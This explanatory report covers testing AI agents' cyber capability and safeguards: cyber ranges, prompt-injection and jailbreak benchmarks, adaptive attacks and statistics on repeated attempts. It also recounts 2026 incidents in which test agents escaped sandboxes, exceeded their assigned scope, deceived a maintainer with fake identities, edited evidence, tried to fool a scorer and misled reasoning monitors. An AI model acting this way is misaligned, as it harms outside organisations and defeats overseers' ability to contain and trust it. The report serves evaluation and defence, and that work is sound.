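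Many intruders don't need a software flaw. On the undefended company network, the attacker used default passwords, reused passwords and the company's own administrative tools to take over 11 machines. How realistic that is depends on how many companies leave default passwords in place. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised installing updates, controlling access and keeping logs, which suggests it thinks a fair number of companies neglect these basics.

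Ranges can also be harder to attack than real networks. On the hospital and government network, the attacker sent 21 phishing emails, which all failed because the range had no simulated staff to open them. At a real hospital group, a staff member might well have clicked on one. Token limits and two-hour timeouts also hold models back, and a human accomplice could get them past many of the points where they stalled.

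Direct evidence from real networks is limited, but it does not suggest that tests on simulated networks greatly overstate what AI agents can do. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team of AI agents tested the security of a university network with 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of ten human participants. The agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 reached real organisations' systems.

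When deciding whether to release a model, developers should interpret its range results according to the victims in their threat model. A model that finishes The Last Ones is a danger to small firms with poor security, and its developer should plan safeguards accordingly. The same result is much weaker evidence about the risk to banks, so a bank regulator would be right to ask for a test on a network with working defences before drawing any conclusion. UK AISI plans to build such ranges, with active monitoring and real-time response.

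### When a model attacks something outside its task

Evaluators can also use a simulated network to test whether a model stays within its task. They name some systems as targets, put others within reach, and record what the model does to the systems that aren't targets. Short capture-the-flag tasks usually can't test this because they contain nothing to attack besides the target.

In September 2026, UK AISI reported results from tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it had run before the model's release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks reach their victims through software they depend on. Nobody had asked for one, and the targets were outside the assigned task.

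These percentages reflect both conduct and skill, because a model has to attempt the attack and then succeed. If both models attempted it in 40% of runs, Astra would have succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, and the whole difference would come from skill. If both instead succeeded whenever they tried, Astra would have attempted the attack nearly five times as often as Sol. On Irregular's easy tasks, Astra scored 63% and Sol 14%, which is about the gap in skill that the first explanation requires, though the tests differ and the match may be a coincidence. To separate conduct from skill, evaluators need to report how often each model started an out-of-scope attack as well as how often it finished one.

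OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. It also criticises the launch announcement for leaving out the less flattering outside results. OpenAI's system card for Astra also reports a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

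The results need not contradict each other, because a model may behave well in ordinary coding work and badly in a hacking exercise, where overstepping is more useful and the set-up encourages aggression. OpenAI's simulation resembles what most customers will ask the coding agent to do, while UK AISI's resembles a customer pointing it at a network. Unclear instructions do not fully explain UK AISI's result. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Astra still took out-of-scope actions in a minority of cases when the evaluators had stated the limits explicitly.

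Astra may also have recognised some of the tests. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what its own results can show. It could also distort UK AISI's result in either direction. A model that recognises that a network is simulated might hide a tendency to overstep, or it might attack more freely because nobody will get hurt.

Operators of a range have to decide how much of this behaviour to allow. In the Dynamic Cyber Ranges experiments, when the defenders blocked the attacking agents, the agents attacked the platform that hosted the range and the defender's machine. One agent found the defender's instructions, which contained the administrators' passwords, on a shared computer. Another looked up published solutions on the internet and reached 19 flags, of which the researchers could verify only 14 as legitimate. The researchers then added explicit limits to the agents' instructions and put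 the attacker and defender on separate machines.

Making a range more realistic can also make it riskier. OpenAI says that UK AISI gave agents on one of its ranges live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. This removes an artificial handicap but also connects the agents to systems outside the range. Cutting the connection makes the test safer but less realistic, because the evaluator has to guess which tools the model would try to download and put copies of them on the range in advance.

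## Attacking the safeguards: testing the system as it will be deployed

UK AISI switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers for its range tests, which makes sense for measuring what the model can do. But customers get the model with classifiers, refusal training, permissions and monitoring in place, so a test of the safeguards has to include all of them.

### Misuse and hijacking

Safeguards have to stop both dishonest users and outsiders who target honest users. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind of attack a jailbreak, in which the user gets the model to do something its developer has forbidden. For example, a criminal might get the coding agent to attack a hospital by describing the job as routine maintenance. Outsiders use prompt injection, as the thief did to reach the online shop's payment records through a package's documentation.

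The agent should refuse to help the criminal. But if it stops working for the shop whenever it finds a suspicious instruction, the payments page stays broken. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets three requirements for a defence against prompt injection. The agent must not carry out the attacker's task, it must still complete the user's task, and when nobody is attacking, it must work about as well as it would without the defence.

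A capability test can't show whether a product resists deceptive users or hijacking. It can show that a model can write an exploit, but not whether it will write one for a customer who lies about his reasons. Hijacking may not require the model to have any unusual ability, since any agent that can send email can send it to the wrong person.

The two kinds of attacker also get different numbers of attempts. A company can ban a customer after fifty suspicious requests, but a hijacker doesn't need an account and can put the same text on a thousand web pages and wait for agents to read it.

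### A simulated office with planted instructions

Many hijacking tests use AgentDojo, an open-source test environment from ETH Zurich. It simulates an office, a travel service, a workplace chat system and a bank, each with tools that an agent can use to read messages, open files or make payments.

The evaluator might ask the agent to summarise the morning's emails, one of which contains a planted instruction to pay a stranger. The software then checks whether the agent wrote the summary and whether any money left the simulated account, so each run has one of four outcomes.

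| | Attacker's task fails | Attacker's task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| User's task succeeds | The agent is safe and useful | The user may not notice the hijacking |
| User's task fails | The attacker has still stopped the work | The user at least has a sign that something is wrong |

He and colleagues report three figures: the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task, and the share of clean runs in which it does so. The second figure can reveal that a defence with a low attack success rate also keeps the agent from completing its task. PromptGuard, a filter, discards any email or document it flags, including the information the agent needs. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test in which PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than a rival defence, but the agent completed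 the user's task only 16% of the time.

### CAISI's experiments with AgentDojo

In January 2025, CAISI's *Technical Blog* reported a study of agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's standard attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model using a random sample of the office tasks, and tried them on other office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

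The model was the same in both tests, so the 11% was low mostly because the attacks were old. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that a real attacker wouldn't need to know much about a victim's systems. The testers developed their attacks on one set of tasks and scored them on another, so the 81% can't come from tailoring each attack to its task. But that figure is for one model from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how vulnerable current models are.

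CAISI also examined five attack tasks separately. They included sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious program, and stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between tasks. The agent often ran the malicious program, which could give an attacker access to the whole computer. If an agent learned to refuse harmless emails but ran malicious programs more often, it could become more dangerous while the average stayed the same.

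When CAISI made 25 attempts at each task, the average rose from 57% to 80%.

### Public competitions

A few government testers can't try everything that many attackers would. Gray Swan, a security company, therefore runs competitions that pay members of the public to attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, then the largest public red-teaming contest. UK AISI and several laboratories sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to commit every type of violation in the contest.

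Attacks through the chat window succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for attacks through text from elsewhere. When the goal was a forbidden action rather than forbidden information, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. This suggests that hijacking through text from elsewhere is the bigger weakness for a coding agent, whose job is to act. However, the comparison was not controlled, because participants chose where and how to attack.

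A later Gray Swan competition focused on hijacking. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Attackers had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. They succeeded against every model, with success rates of 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded less often against coding agents (2.5%) than against agents using other tools (4.8%).

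The concealment rule makes these rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. For the online shop, the 16% is more relevant, because reading about a theft in the agent's final answer wouldn't get the payment records back.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single planted text, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Those advantages are a reason to expect lower rates in practice. But the rates also average over people of very different skill, so an expert could succeed much more often than 0.5% of the time, and a real attacker can practise before approaching the victim. The number of scenarios in which anyone succeeded may be more informative. It was 13 of 37 for Opus 4.5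 and all 37 for Gemini.

The competition also provides evidence that a model's capability is a poor predictor of its security. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a benchmark of hard science questions, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Across all models, the correlation between capability and vulnerability was weak and not statistically significant.

Attacks that worked on a strong model often worked on weaker ones too. The 44 sampled attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An evaluator who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weaker ones will therefore learn very little about its security.

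### Why fixed attack sets overstate security

A developer can train a model on published attacks or write a filter that recognises them, and the system will then score well on a test that reuses those attacks. But real attackers can see what failed and try something else. Adaptive testing imitates this by letting the attacker study the defence, observe the results and revise the attack.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in this way. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that tried to make the user's instructions stand out had allowed as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a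 contest, and collectively they succeeded in every scenario.

He and colleagues found a smaller gap. For defences on one small model, the most successful fixed attack worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. But to save money, they measured the adaptive attacks on 40 especially vulnerable cases, compared with 420 cases for the fixed attacks, so the choice of cases probably explains part of the gap.

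Using many attacks doesn't solve the problem if they are all similar. Help Net Security reports an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model on attacks from two automated tools. New attacks then hijacked the model in 19 of 40 tasks when it had been trained on 7,132 attacks, but in only 11 when it had been trained on 4,282. The researchers blame this partly on tools that find one successful trick and keep rewording it. A difference of eight tasks could be chance, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. A company that says its agent withstood 10,000 attacks should also report how many different kinds it faced.

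*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets and learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. The attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is good evidence for putting some safeguards outside the model, but a filter can recognise a known secret much more easily than one harmful command among the hundreds that a coding agent runs.

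Critics of adaptive testing can object that an attacker with unlimited time will break every defence, which would make the test useless for comparing products. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much it would cost to break. That cost matters for a release decision, because a defence that costs $50,000 to break will deter attackers who expect to make $1,000.

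### Results for models released in 2026

The best published results improved considerably during 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces figures that Anthropic published in July from Gray Swan's hijacking benchmark. Each figure is the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
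| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

Anthropic chose which results to publish, so its rivals might dispute the comparison. Anthropic had also received successful attacks from the earlier competition, both on its own models and on open ones. If it trained on them, a benchmark built from similar attacks would make its newer models look more resistant to attack than they are.

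Anthropic also tests agents that control a web browser. With safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the 3/*n* rule, attackers could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Anthropic reports that without safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time on Opus 5 and 31.5% on Opus 4.8, so most of the improvement came from the model itself.

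Those figures are for models that reason at length before acting. With extended reasoning turned off, the rate fell to 17.8% for Opus 4.8 and rose slightly to 4.3% for Opus 5. A company that tests its agent in one setting and sells it in another may therefore get a misleading result, and it can't predict whether the measured rate will be too high or too low.

An attack's chance of success depends heavily on the kind of work the model is doing. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The coding result is encouraging for a coding agent, but it wouldn't apply if the company deploying the agent later let it use a browser.

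Developers are hard to compare because they publish different kinds of information. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic reported results for four kinds of agent, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 based on known attacks, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.x. The security vendor PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a product to promote, but if the claim is true, a clean score on the other benchmarks would be weak evidence that the model is secure.

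Most of these tests still use simulated tools. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan bug bounty that came closer to testing real products by targeting the software companies use to run their agents. Such a bounty can find failures in the connections between model, permissions and filters that a test of the model alone would miss.

### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose each attempt to hijack the coding agent has a 2% chance of success, whatever happened on earlier attempts. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.98^*n*, which is about 18% for 10 attempts, just over 50% for 35 and 87% for 100. To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 5%, the company would need to cut the success rate to about 0.05% per attempt, or one in 2,000. Demonstrating a rate that low at 95% confidence would take nearly 6,000 attempts with no successes.

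The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which they usually aren't. An average of 2% could mean that the agent has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt in every scenario. It could also mean that the agent always fails in 2% of scenarios and never in the others, so that even after 100 attempts, attacks would have succeeded in only 2% of scenarios. Published results fall between these extremes. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

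| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, hijacking benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimated the risk in every case. That is expected if some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, because repeated attempts at the hard ones mostly fail. Readers should therefore treat the 87% as a warning about small percentages, and evaluators should directly measure success over many attempts.

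The formula can also underestimate the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the 50th attempt than on the first. In Gray Swan's hijacking competition, successes kept coming at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. An attacker who finds a reliable method can use it on every customer, so a company with 10,000 customers might suffer thousands of thefts on the same day.

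### What a pass mark could require

There is no agreed pass mark, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI has asked industry how it measures the security of agents. The figures below illustrate what a standard for the coding agent might contain.

| Element | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Product | The version that customers will get, with its real tools, permissions and safeguards |
| Attacker effort | Ten experienced testers for two weeks, with a description of the defences and a prize for each new kind of success |
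| Attempts | At least 6,000 across many scenarios, with success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts |
| Severe outcomes | No theft of passwords or customer data, and no untrusted program running outside an isolated area |
| Minor outcomes | Success in under 5% of scenarios within 100 attempts |
| Usefulness | At least 90% of the normal task success rate while under attack |
| Retesting | After any change to the model, tools or safeguards, and every three months with new attacks |

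The requirement on severe outcomes is the hardest to meet. Participants in both competitions broke every model, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. Probably no agent would pass a standard that required the model to be impossible to hijack. A more realistic standard would require that a hijacked agent can't cause severe harm. In the online shop example, the company could run the agent's tests on an isolated machine without the database password. An attacker might still take over the agent but would not get the payment records.

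That approach works only if the testers have an accurate copy of the customer's systems. A standard AgentDojo test has no build server, so it would have missed the theft. Testers also need to cover everything the agent reads, including messages from other agents. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports that coding agents posted a secret token in 15% of trials when other agents pressed them for it, compared with 2% on an ordinary forum.

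Misuse needs a separate pass mark, because the agent should refuse a criminal but still help a customer who is testing her own network. A tester could send matched pairs of requests, one with evidence of permission and one without, and count both wrongful help and wrongful refusals. The company could also get credit for banning attackers quickly. If it closes an account after five suspicious requests, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 100 attempts matters less, unless attackers can easily open new accounts.

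Instead of a percentage, a standard could also specify the effort needed for the first severe success. Safes are already rated by how many minutes they withstand an expert with tools. A requirement that the agent withstand 800 hours of expert attack would be easy for a buyer to understand and would automatically become stricter as testers improved. But one lucky tester could decide the result, so the standard would need several independent teams. At $150 an hour, 800 hours of testing would also cost $120,000, which a frontier laboratory could pay for every major release but a five-person company could not.

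## When test environments reached real systems: the evidence from the 2026 incidents

Capability tests, cyber ranges and attacks on safeguards are safe to run only if the agent stays inside the test. In 2026, several agents acted outside it, breaking into real companies, publishing malware that ran on strangers' computers and trying to trick the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code.

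The agents reached outsiders in three ways. Irregular built tests for its customer Anthropic with an internet connection that neither company realised was open. UK AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment. A precaution that works against one of these may not prevent the others.

### A fictional company with a real domain

Irregular tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company's production database. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the model had to explore the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular's engineers gave the model a company name they had invented and the internal addresses of the simulated target.

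The invented name matched a real domain. Irregular normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to an existing company or website, but this domain was obscure and the check missed it. Even a perfect check would go out of date, because people keep registering new domains. Irregular now says evaluators need to repeat the check before every run.

The matching name would have been harmless if the models had had no internet access. In most runs, they still attacked the simulated company. In a handful, they went to the real domain, which had poor security, and got into a production database. One model went to another site with a similar name and found credentials that someone had posted publicly.

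Irregular says the incident involved a few of its customers, but doesn't name them. Anthropic gave the first public account on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead, and took credentials and several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic's prompt had told the model it had no internet access. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

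Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic reports three incidents, each in a different scenario. In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

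Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The same partner had built that test. A better check on company names would not have prevented the malicious package or the scan. All four incidents depended on the open connection, so closing it matters more than choosing better names.

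### Why the monitoring missed it

A burst of password guesses on an ordinary company network is a reason to call the security team, but in a hacking test it is part of the task. Irregular says that existing monitoring tools and most classifiers flag most of this legitimate attack activity, so the few actions that matter get lost among the false alarms. Those actions usually came hundreds of turns into a run. Irregular also has to work quickly, typically running thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours.

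Suppose 10,000 simulations each set off 50 alarms, and in one simulation the model attacks a real company. A reviewer who spent a minute on each alarm would need more than 8,000 hours, or about four working years, to check them all.

Monitoring where the traffic goes would be much easier. If a test is supposed to have no internet access, any connection to an outside address is a fault, whatever the model is doing with it. The monitor needs only a list of the addresses that belong to the simulation. This works less well when the evaluator allows internet access, because the monitor then has to distinguish a model downloading a tool from one attacking the site that hosts it.

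Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents it found, and neither had noticed anything.

Reviewing old transcripts helped but was fallible. Anthropic's first review used AI agents to search the transcripts and missed a set of runs that had internet access. Staff found those runs, and through them the January incident, in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further cases of similar severity.

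That result is reassuring, but transcripts can mislead AI reviewers. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was getting hurt.

### Internet access granted on purpose

UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges when its incident occurred. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs across seven models, with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off and internet access turned on so that the agents could download tools.

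On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within about an hour. It then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

Most of these actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

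The agents didn't break out of their sandbox, the isolated environment that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits it was too slow to reconsider as models improved. It had some warning, because a week before the alarm it had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The set-up was partly to blame. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, either. But in other runs, agents overstepped even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

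Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), while the other five models took none in 44 runs. If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally likely to overstep and the runs were independent, there would be only about a 2% chance that Sol had at most one of the ten bad runs. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A single lapse could therefore lead to several others.

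### A break-out at OpenAI

OpenAI had isolated its agents, but they broke out through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

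In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must attack a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

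The benchmark was part of the cause. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, so many agents had impossible tasks and started looking for ways to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says the agents found a universal cheat within four hours.

They didn't use the cheat, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They spent the next few days trying to fool the scorer, and most of those who attacked Hugging Face hoped to find out how it worked. But OpenAI hadn't set up the scorer to read transcripts, so the cheat would have worked immediately.

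OpenAI also had a warning on 4 July, when agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations, replaced the service with a fresh copy and approved a restart on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were using the new copy to communicate. OpenAI had dealt with the vulnerability it knew about, but agents could still use the service to leave messages where other agents could find them.

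### Counts that can't be compared

The published figures differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What it counts | Number | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Runs with unsanctioned actions on the live internet | 10, with 19 actions | 122 runs |
| Anthropic, July | Runs in which Claude got into a real organisation's systems | 6, in three incidents | 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access |
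| Anthropic, later | The same | 7, in four incidents | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds |
| Irregular | Incidents in its advanced simulations | Given only as a rate | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations |
| METR, on OpenAI | Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 | Tens of thousands of agents |

AISI's figure works out to 8.2% of runs, and Anthropic's July figure to about 1 in 23,500. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's, but its tests were not necessarily that much more dangerous.

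AISI counted all attempts, including failed ones, while Anthropic counted only cases in which the model gained access to someone's systems. AISI's count would be much lower under Anthropic's definition, because its agents' most serious attempts failed.

The denominators differ even more. AISI's 122 runs all had internet access and used the same kind of long, difficult task. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were those in which Claude could have obtained access, and may include many with no open connection. Including such runs lowers the rate without making anyone safer. Anthropic's wider search even included tests unrelated to hacking, and seven runs out of its 481 million would be a rate of about 1 in 69 million.

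OpenAI's 700 agents are hard to express as a rate because they all took part in a single attack. After one agent found a way in and told the others, hundreds joined within hours. The rate could be several per cent if each agent is counted separately, but there was only one incident.

To make such figures comparable, evaluators would need to report how many runs had a working connection outside the test environment, how long those runs lasted, how many involved an attempt, and how many succeeded. They would also need to say whether the agents could influence one another.

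### What it would take to certify a test environment

Suppose the company behind the coding agent wants to certify that an agent under test attacks an outsider in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, the rate that Irregular reports. To claim this at 95% confidence, it would need about 30,000 runs without an incident, by the rule of three (3/30,000 = 1/10,000). The exact number, from solving 0.9999^*n* = 0.05, is 29,956. If one incident occurred, the company would need about 47,000 runs for the same claim.

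A typical set of pre-release tests is much smaller. If Irregular ran 5,000 simulations with no incident, it could claim only that the incident rate was below about 1 in 1,700. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. At 10 hours each, 30,000 runs would take 300,000 hours, so the company would need 6,250 agents running at once to finish in two days.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every incident and that future runs will resemble past ones. If reviewers catch only half of the incidents, 30,000 apparently clean runs support a claim of 1 in 5,000. The real domain matched the company name in one particular scenario, so 30,000 clean runs of other scenarios would not have exposed the problem. A new model may also find a way out of the test environment that its predecessor missed.

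Even if the company could prove its claim, the rate might be too high. A laboratory that ran as many tests as Anthropic reviewed in July could have up to 14 incidents at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

An assessor would therefore do better to inspect the environment than to count clean runs. She can try to connect to an outside address from each machine that the agent can use. If any attempt succeeds, the environment fails. This check takes little effort, and it would probably have exposed the open connection in Irregular's tests before any model used it.

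Inspecting settings would not have protected Hugging Face, because an inspection cannot reveal a software flaw that nobody knows about. To find such flaws, the company has to attack its own containment, preferably with the most capable model available. AISI published a benchmark for such tests in March 2026. But containment that withstands today's model may not withstand the next one, so the company also needs a second barrier and someone ready to stop the run.

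Deliberate internet access needs its own requirement, because an inspector who finds the connection open will be told that it is intentional. AISI now expects its evaluators to justify internet access each time. It is also adding finer network controls to its ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

### Bad configuration or bad conduct?

Irregular believes that its incident is weak evidence about any particular model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most frontier models could have broken in. The poor protection explains why the attacks succeeded, but it doesn't explain why they started when models in the great majority of runs stayed inside the simulation.

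In July, Anthropic also considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model behaves in ways its developer does not intend. The argument was reasonable, since a model assigned to break into a simulated system is not much to blame if the system turns out to be real. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, and Claude kept describing what it found as part of a simulation.

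Anthropic later revised its view, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but had no meaningful effect on its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

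Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented this incident, but they are less likely to help with a model that explains away the evidence.

The research model kept attacking in most of the reruns, although it had seemed the best behaved in July because it stopped when it identified its target as real. A single transcript, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually behaves.

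The OpenAI case is harder to blame on a misunderstanding. The instructions clearly limited agents to the specified flaw, and METR found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope. One reasoned that the attack went beyond its task, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and other agents were already taking part. A few agents held back. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did.

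METR's investigation has important limitations. OpenAI chose the dates and could redact non-public information, although METR says its report discloses any redactions important to the conclusions. The investigators had six days to review an enormous amount of text, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have. These problems make the finer details less certain, though they matter less for the finding that agents knew they were out of scope, because OpenAI let the investigators publish examples of the agents' reasoning.

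The evidence from AISI is more ambiguous. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent judged that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real". The agent still seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the targets were "in practice" real people, which does not establish what the agent believed. By October, AISI was describing the agent's behaviour as an alignment failure.

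The incidents had two causes: an open connection and models that did not stop at the edge of the exercise. Fixing either would have kept Irregular's scenarios from harming anyone outside. How worried to be about the models is a separate question. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot". Anthropic considers its own incidents serious but sees no new kind of misalignment in them, because each model was still pursuing its assigned task and did not try to evade oversight.

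The distinction affects what a company would have to report. OpenAI's agents clearly breached the limits their operator had set, so theirs was a control incident as NIST, the NSA and CISA define it. Anthropic's prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope, so a company in the same position could argue that no control incident occurred. A standard could remove this ambiguity by requiring every test prompt to name the permitted targets. That would also make overstepping easier to measure, although UK AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that clear limits won't always prevent it.

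Anthropic tested the models' conduct directly with a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In a separate simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their behaviour there is therefore weak evidence of what they would do to a real company.

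Evaluators had switched off the cyber safeguards in these test environments, so a customer of the coding agent would have some protection that the tests lacked. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of them.

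## Rules for secure test environments

After the incidents of summer 2026, three governments set out how to build safer test environments. On 1 October, UK AISI described changes to its own tests, and on 16 October three US agencies issued ten practices. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which handles signals intelligence and cyber security, published guidance on 12 November.

### What counts as a control incident

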